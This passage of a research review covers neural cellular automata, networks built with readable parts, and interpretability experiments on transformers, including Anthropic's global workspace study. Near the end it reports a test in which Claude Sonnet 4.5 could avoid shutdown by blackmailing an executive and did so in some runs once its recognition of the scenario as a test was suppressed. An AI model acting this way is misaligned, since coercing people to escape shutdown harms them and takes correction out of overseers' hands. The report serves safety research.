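Hartl and colleagues trained one such correction for width and another for height, using a single blue fish emoji at 25 combinations of width and height, each between 25 and 49 pixels. They set β in proportion to the logarithm of the scaling factor, so doubling and halving a dimension use equal and opposite values of β. The corrections also worked at sizes between and somewhat beyond those in training. Without further training, they resized quite different emoji, including a lizard and a fire extinguisher,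 and largely kept the internal details.

All these emoji, however, came from one shared network, which the researchers had trained on 120 emoji at once, with a separate correction for each. They did not expect the controls to work on an independently trained NCA, because two networks can follow equivalent rules with their channels in a different order. An engineer therefore learns little about the weights of one NCA from a control found in another.

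Hartl and colleagues then trained about 25,000 corrections, one for each emoji in a much larger set, and looked for the main directions in which the corrections varied. The strongest direction correlated with the emoji's width (−0.71), and the next with its height (−0.73). Moving the weights along these directions stretched or squashed the result, so the link is causal, but moving along either one also changed the brightness. A direction that added the black outlines typical of one emoji set also made the pictures smaller.

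The directions found this way were almost unrelated to the trained size controls, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Two very different changes to the rule can therefore have much the same effect. Méloux and colleagues similarly found that several explanations passed the same tests. The ambiguity matters less here because an engineer who only wants a bigger fish can use either change, although the two together reveal rather little about how the cells jointly settle on a size.

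Hartl and colleagues also failed at a task with more practical value, which was to find a general direction that would enable NCAs that cannot regenerate to do so. They hope that similar controls exist in living tissue, but their simulated cells have no physics or chemistry, and the paper offers no evidence about real genes. Astonishing Labs, a company that Michael Levin co-founded and partly owns, funded some of the work and has certain rights to related inventions.

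### How much comes from the starting state

Some of the order may come from the starting state, rather than from the rule or the running grid, where all these analyses look for it. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) trained a rule and its starting states together. A second network turned each cell's coordinates into a starting colour, producing a pattern a little like the chemical gradients that a mother's body lays down in an egg. The same rule then had to turn each of 20 starting patterns into a different emoji.

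Montero and colleagues varied the size of the second network and measured how closely its starting patterns resembled the finished emoji. The patterns were only coarse sketches, even though a big enough network could have drawn the emoji itself and left the rule with nothing to do. As the second network grew, the finished emoji improved, but by one measure the starting patterns resembled the targets less. They conclude that a good starting pattern puts the automaton on an easier path to the target rather than closer to it.

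However, the starting pattern could specify an emoji without resembling it. The 20 emoji share one rule, and nothing else in the automaton indicates which to grow, so the starting pattern must carry at least log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to pick one out. Someone who had only the rule could not tell which emoji would appear.

For comparison, Montero and colleagues used an automaton from *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi, 2022). It always starts from the same state, and every living cell receives an extra signal at every step indicating which picture to grow. They trained both kinds with each cell skipping a quarter of its updates, then increased that share up to three quarters. The automata with starting patterns lost little accuracy, while the goal-guided ones quickly went wrong. When both kinds had trained with cells that never skipped updates, both performed badly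 once cells began to skip them. The benefit therefore depends on training with some skipped updates as well as on the starting pattern.

A third experiment shrank both systems to about 1,400 or 1,500 parameters and gave them up to 16 emoji to learn. Errors grew more slowly in the system with starting patterns. Montero and colleagues used three random seeds for each condition. They describe the goal-guided automaton as purely self-organising, which is too strong, since every living cell receives the same outside instruction at every step. The comparison is between giving information once, with a different value for each place, and giving it repeatedly, with the same value everywhere.

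### Running past the trained number of steps

Most of these NCAs were trained on runs of a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps, but a deployed one might run indefinitely. The usual protection is still the pool of earlier grids introduced with the 2020 NCA after some of its patterns failed on longer runs.

Sudhakaran and colleagues used such a pool to train a salamander that moves up, down, left or right on command. They report that it followed a path unlike any in training for thousands of steps without falling apart, on a grid nine times the area of the training grid. This demonstration is encouraging, but it does not measure how often such automata fail. Because of the pool, the length of the run was also less of a departure from training than it seems. Each round of training used 24 grids from the pool and replaced two with a fresh seed. If the replacements were random, a grid went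 through about twelve rounds on average before it was replaced, so training probably included grids that had run for much longer than one round.

Wei's parser was trained without a pool, on runs of at most 24 steps. It then gave correct answers on long strings after running for far longer, with the number of steps rising roughly in line with the string's length. But Wei stopped each run once no value in the grid changed by as much as 0.01 in a step. That test detects a grid that never settles but can miss slow drift, because changes of 0.005 per step would add up to 0.5 after 100 more steps.

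The timing of cell updates during training also seems to matter. Montero and colleagues cite earlier work in which Niklasson, Mordvintsev and Randazzo found that NCAs trained with randomly skipped updates stay stable when the pattern of updates changes, while NCAs trained with every cell updating at once do not. However, an automaton that stays stable under such a change in timing could still drift over a very long run.

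For an NCA without randomness that reaches a truly fixed state, a researcher can prove more about stability than a long run can show. The proof uses the linear map that describes how one step of the rule changes very small disturbances to that state. If every eigenvalue of this map is smaller than 1 in absolute value, all sufficiently small disturbances eventually die out. The calculation does not show how small they must be. An NCA that skips updates at random needs a different argument, because each step may apply a different map.

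## Learning systems built so that their local parts can be read

Wei and colleagues trained their automata first and tried to understand them afterwards. Engineers can also restrict the parts before training, so that whatever the system learns takes a form people can read. Recent designs have done this with logic gates, a stated goal for each neuron, connections meant to follow single concepts, and a fixed rule adapted from the Game of Life. Someone who can read one part of such a system may still not understand the whole, so each design needs checking at both levels.

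### Cells made of logic gates

The local rule of an ordinary NCA is a network with thousands of numerical weights, and a single weight means little on its own. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson et al., 2025) replaces that network with a circuit of logic gates. Each cell holds a string of bits. Every cell runs the same circuit, which computes the cell's new bits from its current bits and those of its eight neighbours. Each gate has two inputs, and the wiring between gates is fixed. Training decides only which of the 16 possible functions, such as AND, OR or exclusive-or (XOR), each gate computes.

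Gradient descent cannot choose among 16 options directly, because it works by changing numbers a little at a time. The team therefore used a method that Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022. Bits become numbers between 0 and 1, and each function becomes a formula that gives the usual answer when both inputs are exactly 0 or 1:

a AND b = ab

a OR b = a + b − ab

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

During training, every gate has a probability for each of the 16 functions and outputs the weighted average of their results. With inputs 0.9 and 0.2, AND gives 0.18 and exclusive-or gives 0.74, so a gate that assigns each a probability of 0.5 outputs 0.46. Backpropagation shifts the probabilities towards functions that lower the loss. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable function, which leaves an ordinary binary circuit.

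The team first trained a circuit to reproduce the Game of Life, using every combination of a cell and its eight neighbours. Each cell has one bit, so there are 512 combinations. The finished circuit got all of them right, which verifies the local rule completely. Every theorem about the Game of Life therefore holds for the circuit, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable, even with full knowledge of the circuit.

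The circuit is correct but large. It has 3,199 gates, though all but 336 just pass on one of their inputs. A circuit that adds up the neighbours with textbook binary adders needs 28 gates. Someone who did not already know the rule would probably struggle to work out "two or three live neighbours" from the 336 gates, and might do better with the table of 512 cases.

The next circuit had to turn a random 16 × 16 grid into a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares within 20 steps. Each cell had eight bits, but training compared only one of them with the target, and only at the last step. Only 22 gates did more than pass on an input, and five remained after the team removed those with no connection to the output. The pattern spreads from the bottom left of the grid to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction.

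The team then tested the circuit outside its training conditions. It still produced a checkerboard on a grid four times as wide and four times as high, given four times as many steps. When the researchers switched off a large block of cells, the rest of the pattern held, and when they switched the cells back on, the pattern filled the gap. The circuit also worked when only a random 60% of cells updated at each step, although all its cells had updated together in training. The same change had destabilised earlier NCAs. A second circuit, trained with these partial updates, recovered better. It consistently made fewer errors than the first when the team ran both on a 64 × 64 grid with partial updates and disabled a random 10 × 10 block at each step.

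Miotti and colleagues drew the five-gate circuit, watched it run and measured its errors, but they did not prove that it always reaches the checkerboard. A grid of 256 cells with eight bits each has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible starting states, so testing can cover almost none of them. But a proof looks feasible because of how the pattern spreads. If the bottom left corner settles from any start, and every other cell settles soon after the cells below it and to its left, then a grid of any size settles in a number of steps proportional to its width. Five gates should be few enough to check both conditions by hand.

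The harder patterns needed far more gates. A 20 × 20 outline of a lizard took 577, and a 14 × 14 grid of coloured stripes took 465. Miotti and colleagues suggest that the size of the circuit adapts to the complexity of the pattern. The Game of Life doesn't fit this explanation well, because its rule can be stated in one sentence but its circuit used 336 gates. The training networks also differed in size, which may have affected the counts. For larger tasks, the team reports that training was numerically unstable and needed extensive tuning. A person can follow any single gate in the lizard circuit, but following all 577 through 12 steps on 128 bits per cell is hardly easier than following an ordinary NCA.

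### Neurons with stated goals

Training an ordinary neural network adjusts every neuron to reduce a single loss for the whole network, and it is often unclear what any one neuron contributes. *A general framework for interpretable neural learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces "infomorphic" neurons, each with its own goal that depends only on the signals reaching that neuron.

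An infomorphic neuron has two groups of inputs. The receptive inputs, R, carry the material to process, such as the pixels of an image. The contextual inputs, C, carry guidance, such as the correct label. The neuron computes a weighted sum of each group and then outputs "high" or "low", with a probability that depends on the two sums. Its goal comes from partial information decomposition, applied to the information that R and C carry about the neuron's output Y:

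G = a × (unique to R) + b × (unique to C) + c × redundant + d × synergistic + e × H(Y | R, C)

The last term is the randomness in the output that neither group of inputs explains. The researchers choose the five numbers a to e. The program estimates each term by counting how often each combination of inputs and output occurs in a batch of examples, then adjusts the neuron's weights to increase G.

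Makkeh and colleagues tried this on three small tasks:

| Task | Context for each neuron | Main goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise handwritten digits with 10 neurons | Whether the image shows that neuron's digit | Redundant | 89.7% correct |
| Encode images of up to 8 bars with 8 neurons | Outputs of the other neurons | Unique to R | Almost all neurons encoded different bars |
| Store patterns in 100 neurons | Outputs of the other neurons | Redundant | 35 patterns stored |

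The goals are easy to justify. A neuron that should detect the digit 3 needs the information that the image and the label share, which is called redundant information. A neuron that should encode a bar no other neuron has encoded needs information unique to its view of the image. In the memory task, the redundancy goal makes the other neurons' outputs predict the pattern, so the network can restore it from a damaged copy. A classical Hopfield network, the standard model for such memories, stores about 14 patterns in 100 neurons.

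The information terms also help find faults. In the bar task, the rare failures occurred when two neurons encoded the same bar. These neurons had low unique information and high redundancy, so an engineer could find them from those values without examining their weights.

The stated goal is less simple than it looks. In the digit and memory tasks, the researchers had to add small incentives for unique and synergistic information, because some neurons otherwise gave the same output every time. The goal also depends on how redundancy is defined, and the researchers chose a definition that works with gradient descent but allows negative amounts of information. When the memory network had more patterns than it could hold, the information unique to the context fell below zero, which is hard to interpret.

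Two groups of inputs are also too few for a hidden layer. If all its neurons are trained to encode information that the image and the label share, many of them will encode the same thing. Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What should a neuron aim for?*, added a third group, the outputs of other neurons in the same layer. The decomposition then has 18 terms, plus the unexplained randomness. With 100 hidden neurons, the obvious goal of maximising information that the image and the label share but the other neurons lack gave 92.8% accuracy on handwritten digits. Searching for the best weights on the 18 terms and the randomness raised accuracy to 94.9%.

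The researchers then set each weight to zero in turn and found that four mattered most. Together, these four describe a useful neuron. It should encode what the image and the label share and other neurons have missed, and avoid what other neurons already encode if it is irrelevant to the label. It may repeat a little of the relevant information that other neurons encode, but it should avoid information available only by combining the image with another input.

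But Schneider and colleagues found these weights with six searches of 1,000 trials each and scored each trial by the accuracy of the whole network, so global information shaped the local goals. They also say the method shows what kind of processing a class of problems requires, not how a network solves a specific task. Someone who wants to know why the network mistook a particular 4 for a 9 still has to examine its weights and activity.

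### Synapses that follow concepts

The company Pathway has tried to build readable parts into a language model. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe it as a network of neurons with two kinds of connection, one fixed after training and one that changes while the model reads. They call the changing connections synapses and explain them by analogy with reasoning. Each neuron stands for a fact, and the synapse σ(i, j) gives the strength with which fact i implies fact j. Two rules govern them:

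- If neuron i has activity X(i), it contributes X(i) × σ(i, j) to neuron j.
- If neuron i has activity Y(i) and neuron j then has activity X(j), σ(i, j) grows by Y(i) × X(j).

The second rule is a form of Hebbian learning, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". Suppose the synapse from neuron i to neuron j has strength 0.2 and both neurons reach an activity of 0.5. The synapse grows by 0.25 to 0.45, so the next time neuron i has an activity of 0.5, it contributes 0.225 to neuron j instead of 0.1. In this way, the synapses store the model's memory of the text so far.

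These rules are local because each synapse's update uses only the two neurons it joins. But unlike the cells of an automaton, the neurons have no fixed neighbourhood that limits how far influence can travel in a step. The GPU version stores a compressed memory instead of separate synapses. To study the synapses, Kosowski and colleagues reconstructed them from the neurons' activity.

They did this for part of one layer of a model trained on translated speeches from the European Parliament. They then searched the reconstructed synapses for ones that distinguished sentences containing a concept from sentences without it. Some synapses strengthened when the text mentioned a currency, and others when it mentioned a country. The same synapse responded to both the English "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling".

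To check the currency synapse, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. They paired every currency sentence with every politics sentence, and the synapse was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95% of the 2,500 pairs. Chance alone would almost never produce such a result. They report a rank correlation of 0.86, while the pair counts imply 0.89, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

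This is good evidence that one synapse distinguishes sentences about currencies from sentences about other political subjects. Testing on new sentences matters because a search through many synapses would turn up some that fit the original sentences by luck. But Kosowski and colleagues call the synapse monosemantic, meaning that it stands for a single concept, which requires it to stay weak for related concepts too. Sentences about prices, banks or budgets would have been a harder test than sentences about politics in general. The test was also purely observational. If the model uses the synapse to handle currencies, setting it to zero should change how the model translates currency names but little else.

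Reading a few synapses also reveals little about the rest. In another model, the researchers examined the fixed connections among 8,192 neurons, which form about 67 million possible pairs. They kept only the 46,820 strongest connections and found that the neurons formed densely connected groups, which arose during training. Kosowski and colleagues think the groups help related neurons reinforce one another. That is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the groups exist, not what they do. All the evidence described here comes from the company that built the model, so it would be much stronger if outside researchers reproduced it.

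### A Game of Life rule in every layer

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, kept a network's ordinary learned weights and added a fixed local rule to each layer. The units of a layer lie on a grid, like the pixels of an image. For each unit, the rule takes the average activity of the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes two numbers from it. B is highest when the average is near 5/8, and S is highest when it is near 3/8. If z is the output that the unit would ordinarily have, on the same scale, the new output is roughly

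(1 − z) × B + z × S

A unit that is off tends to turn on when about five neighbours are on, and a unit that is on tends to stay on when about three are. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell turns on when three neighbours are on and stays on when two or three are. Training can change the activity that the rule responds to, but not the rule itself.

In a network with ten fully connected hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, the rule raised the smoothness of the activity maps from 0.09 to 0.96. Cohen and Gilmore measured smoothness as the share of the variation in a map that occurs at coarse scales. In the early layers, the maps show the shape of the digit, while those of the plain network show only speckle. Networks that started from different random weights also developed similar activity in the same places, with a correlation of 0.82 in the last hidden layer, compared with about zero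 for plain networks. Averaging the weights of five such networks gave a network that was 88.8% accurate, while averaging five plain ones gave a network that did no better than guessing.

Accuracy on held-out digits fell from 98.4% to 96.2%. Cohen and Gilmore got most of the smoothness with a smaller loss of accuracy when they replaced the Game of Life rule with a simple blur, which mixes each unit's output with the average of the neighbouring inputs. A strong blur gave a smoothness of 0.97 and an accuracy of 98.1%. The Game of Life rule had a distinctive effect on the agreement between networks. In the deeper layers, agreement rose from 0.11 before training to 0.83 after, so the networks had mostly learned it. With a blur strong enough to produce agreement, the networks already agreed at 0.74 before training.

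Saliency maps can look coherent and still mislead. They mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's answer, and in the ten-layer network they highlighted the digit. But when Cohen and Gilmore replaced pixels with noise, accuracy fell to 85.3% if the noise covered the digit and to 79.8% if it covered the same number of background pixels. The network therefore did not rely mainly on the digit, and the maps showed only where the fixed rule was sensitive.

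The maps were more trustworthy in a small convolutional network, which combines nearby pixels. Noise on the digit cut its accuracy to 60.5%, while noise on the background left it at 96.3%. The rule also raised this network's accuracy on noisy images to 91.7%, compared with 76.4% for the plain version, though blurs reached up to 90.9%. Cohen has a patent pending on the method and so has a commercial interest in these results, but the comparisons with the blur are the kind of test a sceptic would ask for.

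### What readable parts cost and what they leave open

Where researchers measured the cost in accuracy, it was small:

| Design and task | With readable parts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Infomorphic, 10 neurons, digits | 89.7% | 91.9%, logistic regression |
| Infomorphic, 2,000 hidden neurons, digits | 97.5% | 98.0%, backpropagation |
| Infomorphic, 100 hidden neurons, photographs | 42.5% | 42.2%, backpropagation |
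| ConwayNet, ten layers, digits | 96.2% | 98.4%, same network without the rule |

However, these systems are small and the digit task is easy. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, on which good image networks score well over 90%. Equal accuracy at 42% is therefore little evidence of how much accuracy a network that is good at the task would lose. In ConwayNet, the fully connected networks lost up to five points of accuracy, while a much deeper convolutional network gained 0.8 points on the same photographs.

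Kosowski and colleagues say that Dragon Hatchling matches transformers of the 2019 GPT-2 design at equal sizes between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. This is a harder test than digits, but the models are still far smaller than the current leading ones. Miotti and colleagues did not compare their circuits with an ordinary NCA on the same task. Their lizard is a single-colour outline, whereas the 2020 NCA grew one in full colour.

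People can know exactly what each part of a system does and still be surprised by what many parts do together. In one version of the network that Schneider and colleagues built, every hidden neuron received the outputs of all the others. Accuracy rose as the layer grew to 500 neurons and then began to fall, although every neuron had the same goal as before. The researchers found that activity in larger layers no longer settled, probably because too many neurons were influencing one another. Limiting each neuron to 100 connections from other hidden neurons solved the problem. But the neurons' goal has no term for settling, and the researchers discovered the problem by building larger networks.

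ConwayNet is an even clearer example. Cohen and Gilmore also tried a rule with one change, which let an active unit stay on with either two or three active neighbours instead of only three. Accuracy rose to 98.2%, but agreement between independently trained networks fell from 0.83 to zero, and the coarse pattern no longer persisted from layer to layer. Although both rules fit on one line, Cohen and Gilmore had to train networks with each to learn how the rules' effects differed. They had screened the rules in short training runs, but coherence early in training did not predict coherence at the end.

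Physicists have laws that predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Cohen and Gilmore take that kind of law as their model, as do Kosowski and colleagues, who hope eventually to use short tests to bound how a large model will reason over long runs. Cohen and Gilmore say that their own work does not establish any law for the network at large scale. Gases have such laws partly because their molecules are interchangeable. Neurons that follow the same update rule still have different connections after training, and the currency synapse is informative only because it behaves differently from most other synapses.

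## Experiments on structure inside language models

Pathway tried to build a language model with readable synapses, but most language models are ordinary transformers. Nobody planned what each of their parts would do, so researchers have to look for the structure after training.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. Each layer of the model uses these lists to compute an update, then adds it to them. A layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. An attention head working on one token scores the earlier tokens for relevance and adds a weighted mix of information from them. After the last layer, the model converts the final list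 into a score for every token that could come next.

Attention reaches across the whole text, so a transformer is self-organising only in the looser sense that no head is designed to direct the others. Training optimises only the whole model's prediction of the next token, so nobody has designed the arrangement if certain heads come to work together or information collects in one place.

### Heads that carry information jointly

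Neuroscientists reported in 2022 that the brain regions behind complex thought interact synergistically, while sensory and motor regions interact more redundantly. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar layout in language models.

They gave each model 60 short prompts, such as correcting a sentence or inventing a sport for Mars, and let it generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the overall size of each head's output as a single number. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two current values give about the two values at the next token, and split this information into 16 terms. Synergy is the term for information that the two heads carry only jointly, at both the current token and the next. They defined redundancy as information that each of the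 two heads carries by itself at both tokens.

They averaged synergy and redundancy over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head ranked 900th for synergy and 200th for redundancy, counting from the lowest, would score 700.

The middle layers had the highest scores in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and the first and last layers had the lowest. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the researchers measured its experts, which are blocks within a layer, only a few of which are used for each token. The researchers also examined copies of Pythia-1B saved throughout its training. The pattern was absent from the earliest copies and formed gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it. Subtracting ranks always puts some heads at the top, even in a model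 with hardly any synergy, so the evidence is the location of the high-scoring heads rather than the size of their scores.

The study measured synergy only between pairs of heads, so it would miss synergy that needs three or more. Riedl and Rosas also point out this restriction, and Rosas worked on both papers. The study also reduced each head's output to its size, which discards most of its content, since two heads with opposite outputs of equal size get the same number. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they made this simplification and left out the MLPs, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters.

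To test whether the synergistic heads matter, the researchers silenced heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with silencing them in five random orders. They gave the damaged and intact models the same text and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed. The difference was larger when they started with the most synergistic heads than when they used a random order.

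The paper's introduction also mentions removing redundant parts, but the comparison with redundant heads used noise instead. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads, of the redundant heads, or of a random set, then tested the model on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant heads.

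Both results fit the claim that synergistic heads are important. But these heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random sets could come from any layer. Damage to the middle layers may harm the model more, whether or not the heads there are synergistic. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and left the others fixed. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the redundant half. The gaps were about 1.4 and 5 times the typical variation between runs, respectively, with five runs per condition. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers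 suggest that supervised training encourages memorising, which any part of the network can do, but they did not test this. The question about layers also applies to this experiment.

### When other layers take over

Silencing a part of a language model and watching the output can mislead researchers about what the part does, because other parts may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this compensation after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Wang and colleagues had already described "backup behaviour" in 2022.

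McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that call for a known fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring token. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recompute the later layers.

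For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer can also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. When the team removed attention layer 18 in one example, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the chosen token, lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, can't explain this compensation, because the team trained the model without it.

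A small invented case shows how compensation hides a contribution. Suppose that four sources make up the score for the token "baseball":

| Source | Intact model | Layer A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +4 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | +1 | +3 |
| Later MLP C | −2 | −1 |
| Everything else | +3 | +3 |
| Total score | 6 | 5 |

Suppose layer A normally contributes 4 to the score and layer B contributes 1. Removing A lowers the score by only 1, because B then adds 2 more and layer C subtracts 1 less. Removing B also lowers the score by 1 if nothing compensates for it. A researcher who relied on single removals would therefore rate A and B as equally important.

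One remedy is to remove several parts together. With A and B removed and C still at −1, the score is 2, a drop of 4 rather than the 2 that the separate removals suggest. Another is to hold the later parts at the values they had in the intact model. With A removed, B held at +1 and C held at −2, the score is again 2, and the drop of 4 is A's full contribution.

The direct effect of 4 describes what layer A does in the intact model, while the total effect of 1 predicts what happens if the layer is removed. An engineer who wants to stop an unwanted behaviour by disabling a layer needs the total effect, because another layer may produce the same behaviour once the first is disabled.

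McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 replaced only layer 18's effect on the score or also other information that layer 18 supplies to the rest of the network. They also found that compensation is usually incomplete. Their result suggests that the redundant heads in the noise experiment may contribute a lot to the intact model, even though the model can easily do without them because other heads carry the same information.

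### A shared workspace that nobody designed

Synergy scores show that heads carry information jointly, but not what that information is about. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to read the content, mainly in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, a proposal from neuroscience that the brain's many specialised processes share information by making it available to all of them. They looked for a similar mechanism in a language model and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

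Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the tokens that the model produces later. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final scoring step gives one direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary token. Moving the activity at layer ℓ along the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce "spider" now or later.

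The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they simply match the next token. In the layers between, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, but the spider direction was active in the middle layers. When they swapped the activity along the spider and ant directions and changed nothing else, the output changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

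The directions can act as a hub only if many different processes can use the same direction. To test this, the researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match China. They repeated this with other countries and with months, animals and numbers, using four kinds of question for each category. The swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

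Most of what the model stores about a concept lies outside these directions and has less influence on the answer. In another set of 90 prompts, the researchers used average activity instead of the lens to find a representation of each concept that served as an unstated step. They split each representation into the part made up of lens directions, which held roughly 10–15% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens directions at their original values, as in the remedy for self-repair, the rate fell to 6%. Later layers had apparently been using the remainder to rebuild the concept in the lens directions.

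The MLPs in the model's middle layers also amplify these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads are particularly good at copying them between positions. Silencing the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy them best reduced the rate at which the model could name a concept artificially added to its activity from 54% to 9%. Silencing random heads from the same layers, a kind of control that the synergy study lacks, did not reduce it.

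These experiments are good evidence that a hub can form without anyone designing it. However, engineers did design the residual stream, a channel that every layer can read and write, so training only had to produce a shared set of directions within it. The hub also makes information available to other processes without directing them, although changing that information changes what many of them do.

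### How much the lens builds in

Erik Hoel, who developed effective information as a test of emergence, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the central result is close to circular. He says the lens picks out activity by its effect on what the model will say, so it is no surprise that the model can report that activity. He also objects to the boundary between the workspace and the final layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call "somewhat post-hoc".

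Hoel is right about reportability, but his argument explains less of the spider result. The ant direction is derived from its effect on producing "ant", yet the swap made the model produce "6". Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the directions for intermediate concepts also encode the answers. If they did, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers should work at the same layers, but the concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier.

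*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) reports mixed results from an independent attempt to repeat the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Neel Nanda ran the tests with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Anthropic had asked him for the review and given him an advance draft. They reproduced the results on translating between languages and found a weak but positive effect on which item the model names. Their attempts with rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model.

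For facts that need two steps, the team found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy. If the model represents both France and Paris partly through a general "Frenchness", swapping France for China could shift the answer away from Paris without any second step. He thinks this is unlikely to explain Anthropic's own results, because of the difference in layers.

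Nanda is convinced that language models have some kind of working memory, but is not convinced by every claim about its structure. The claim that the layers divide into three blocks is one of the weaker ones. Nanda's team found four or five overlapping bands, and Hoel cites an early analysis of open models that found no sharp division, though it was not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that their figure makes the change look sharper because it leaves out some layers.

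The lens can also find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives, so he recommends it more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

### Whether internal measures predict behaviour

A measurement inside a model would be especially useful if it predicted the model's behavior. The synergy pattern in Pythia-1B grows as the model improves, but many things change during training, so such correlations are easy to find. The correlation does not show that synergy causes the improvement, or that the pattern could predict another model's performance. Researchers could test whether it predicts performance by training several models of the same size, ranking them by the strength of the pattern, and comparing that ranking with their scores on new tasks.

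Gurnee and colleagues made a more specific prediction within one model. They measured how strongly the original concept's direction was present before each swap, and this strength predicted how well the swap would work. But the strength varied mostly between categories, highest for countries and lowest for numbers, and the categories also differ in other ways. For example, the model may handle small numbers somewhere else, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

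A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the output. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the researchers could not tell from the readout which tasks depended on it.

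The opposite error is also possible. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when a question required the length of a line. An observer relying on the lens might have concluded that the model was not tracking length at all.

Predictions about unwanted behaviour are harder to test. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The scenario was invented, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for about 30 such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and it wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

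The intervention clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the model may still have recognised the test without saying so. Nanda suggests that the intervention could just have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that what a model writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. Banning those words from the output while leaving the internal activity alone would help to separate the effect of not writing them from the effect of not recognising the test.

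### What a certified score covers

Success rates such as 70% describe the cases that researchers tried. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to extend them, with a stated margin of error, to cases that nobody tried. The evaluator first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each should occur. Every test draws one input and one intervention at random and gives a score Y between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the explanation predicted the output correctly and 0 if it did not. The guarantee applies to the average score over the whole declared population:

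θ = E[Y(input, intervention)]

If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average differs from θ by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

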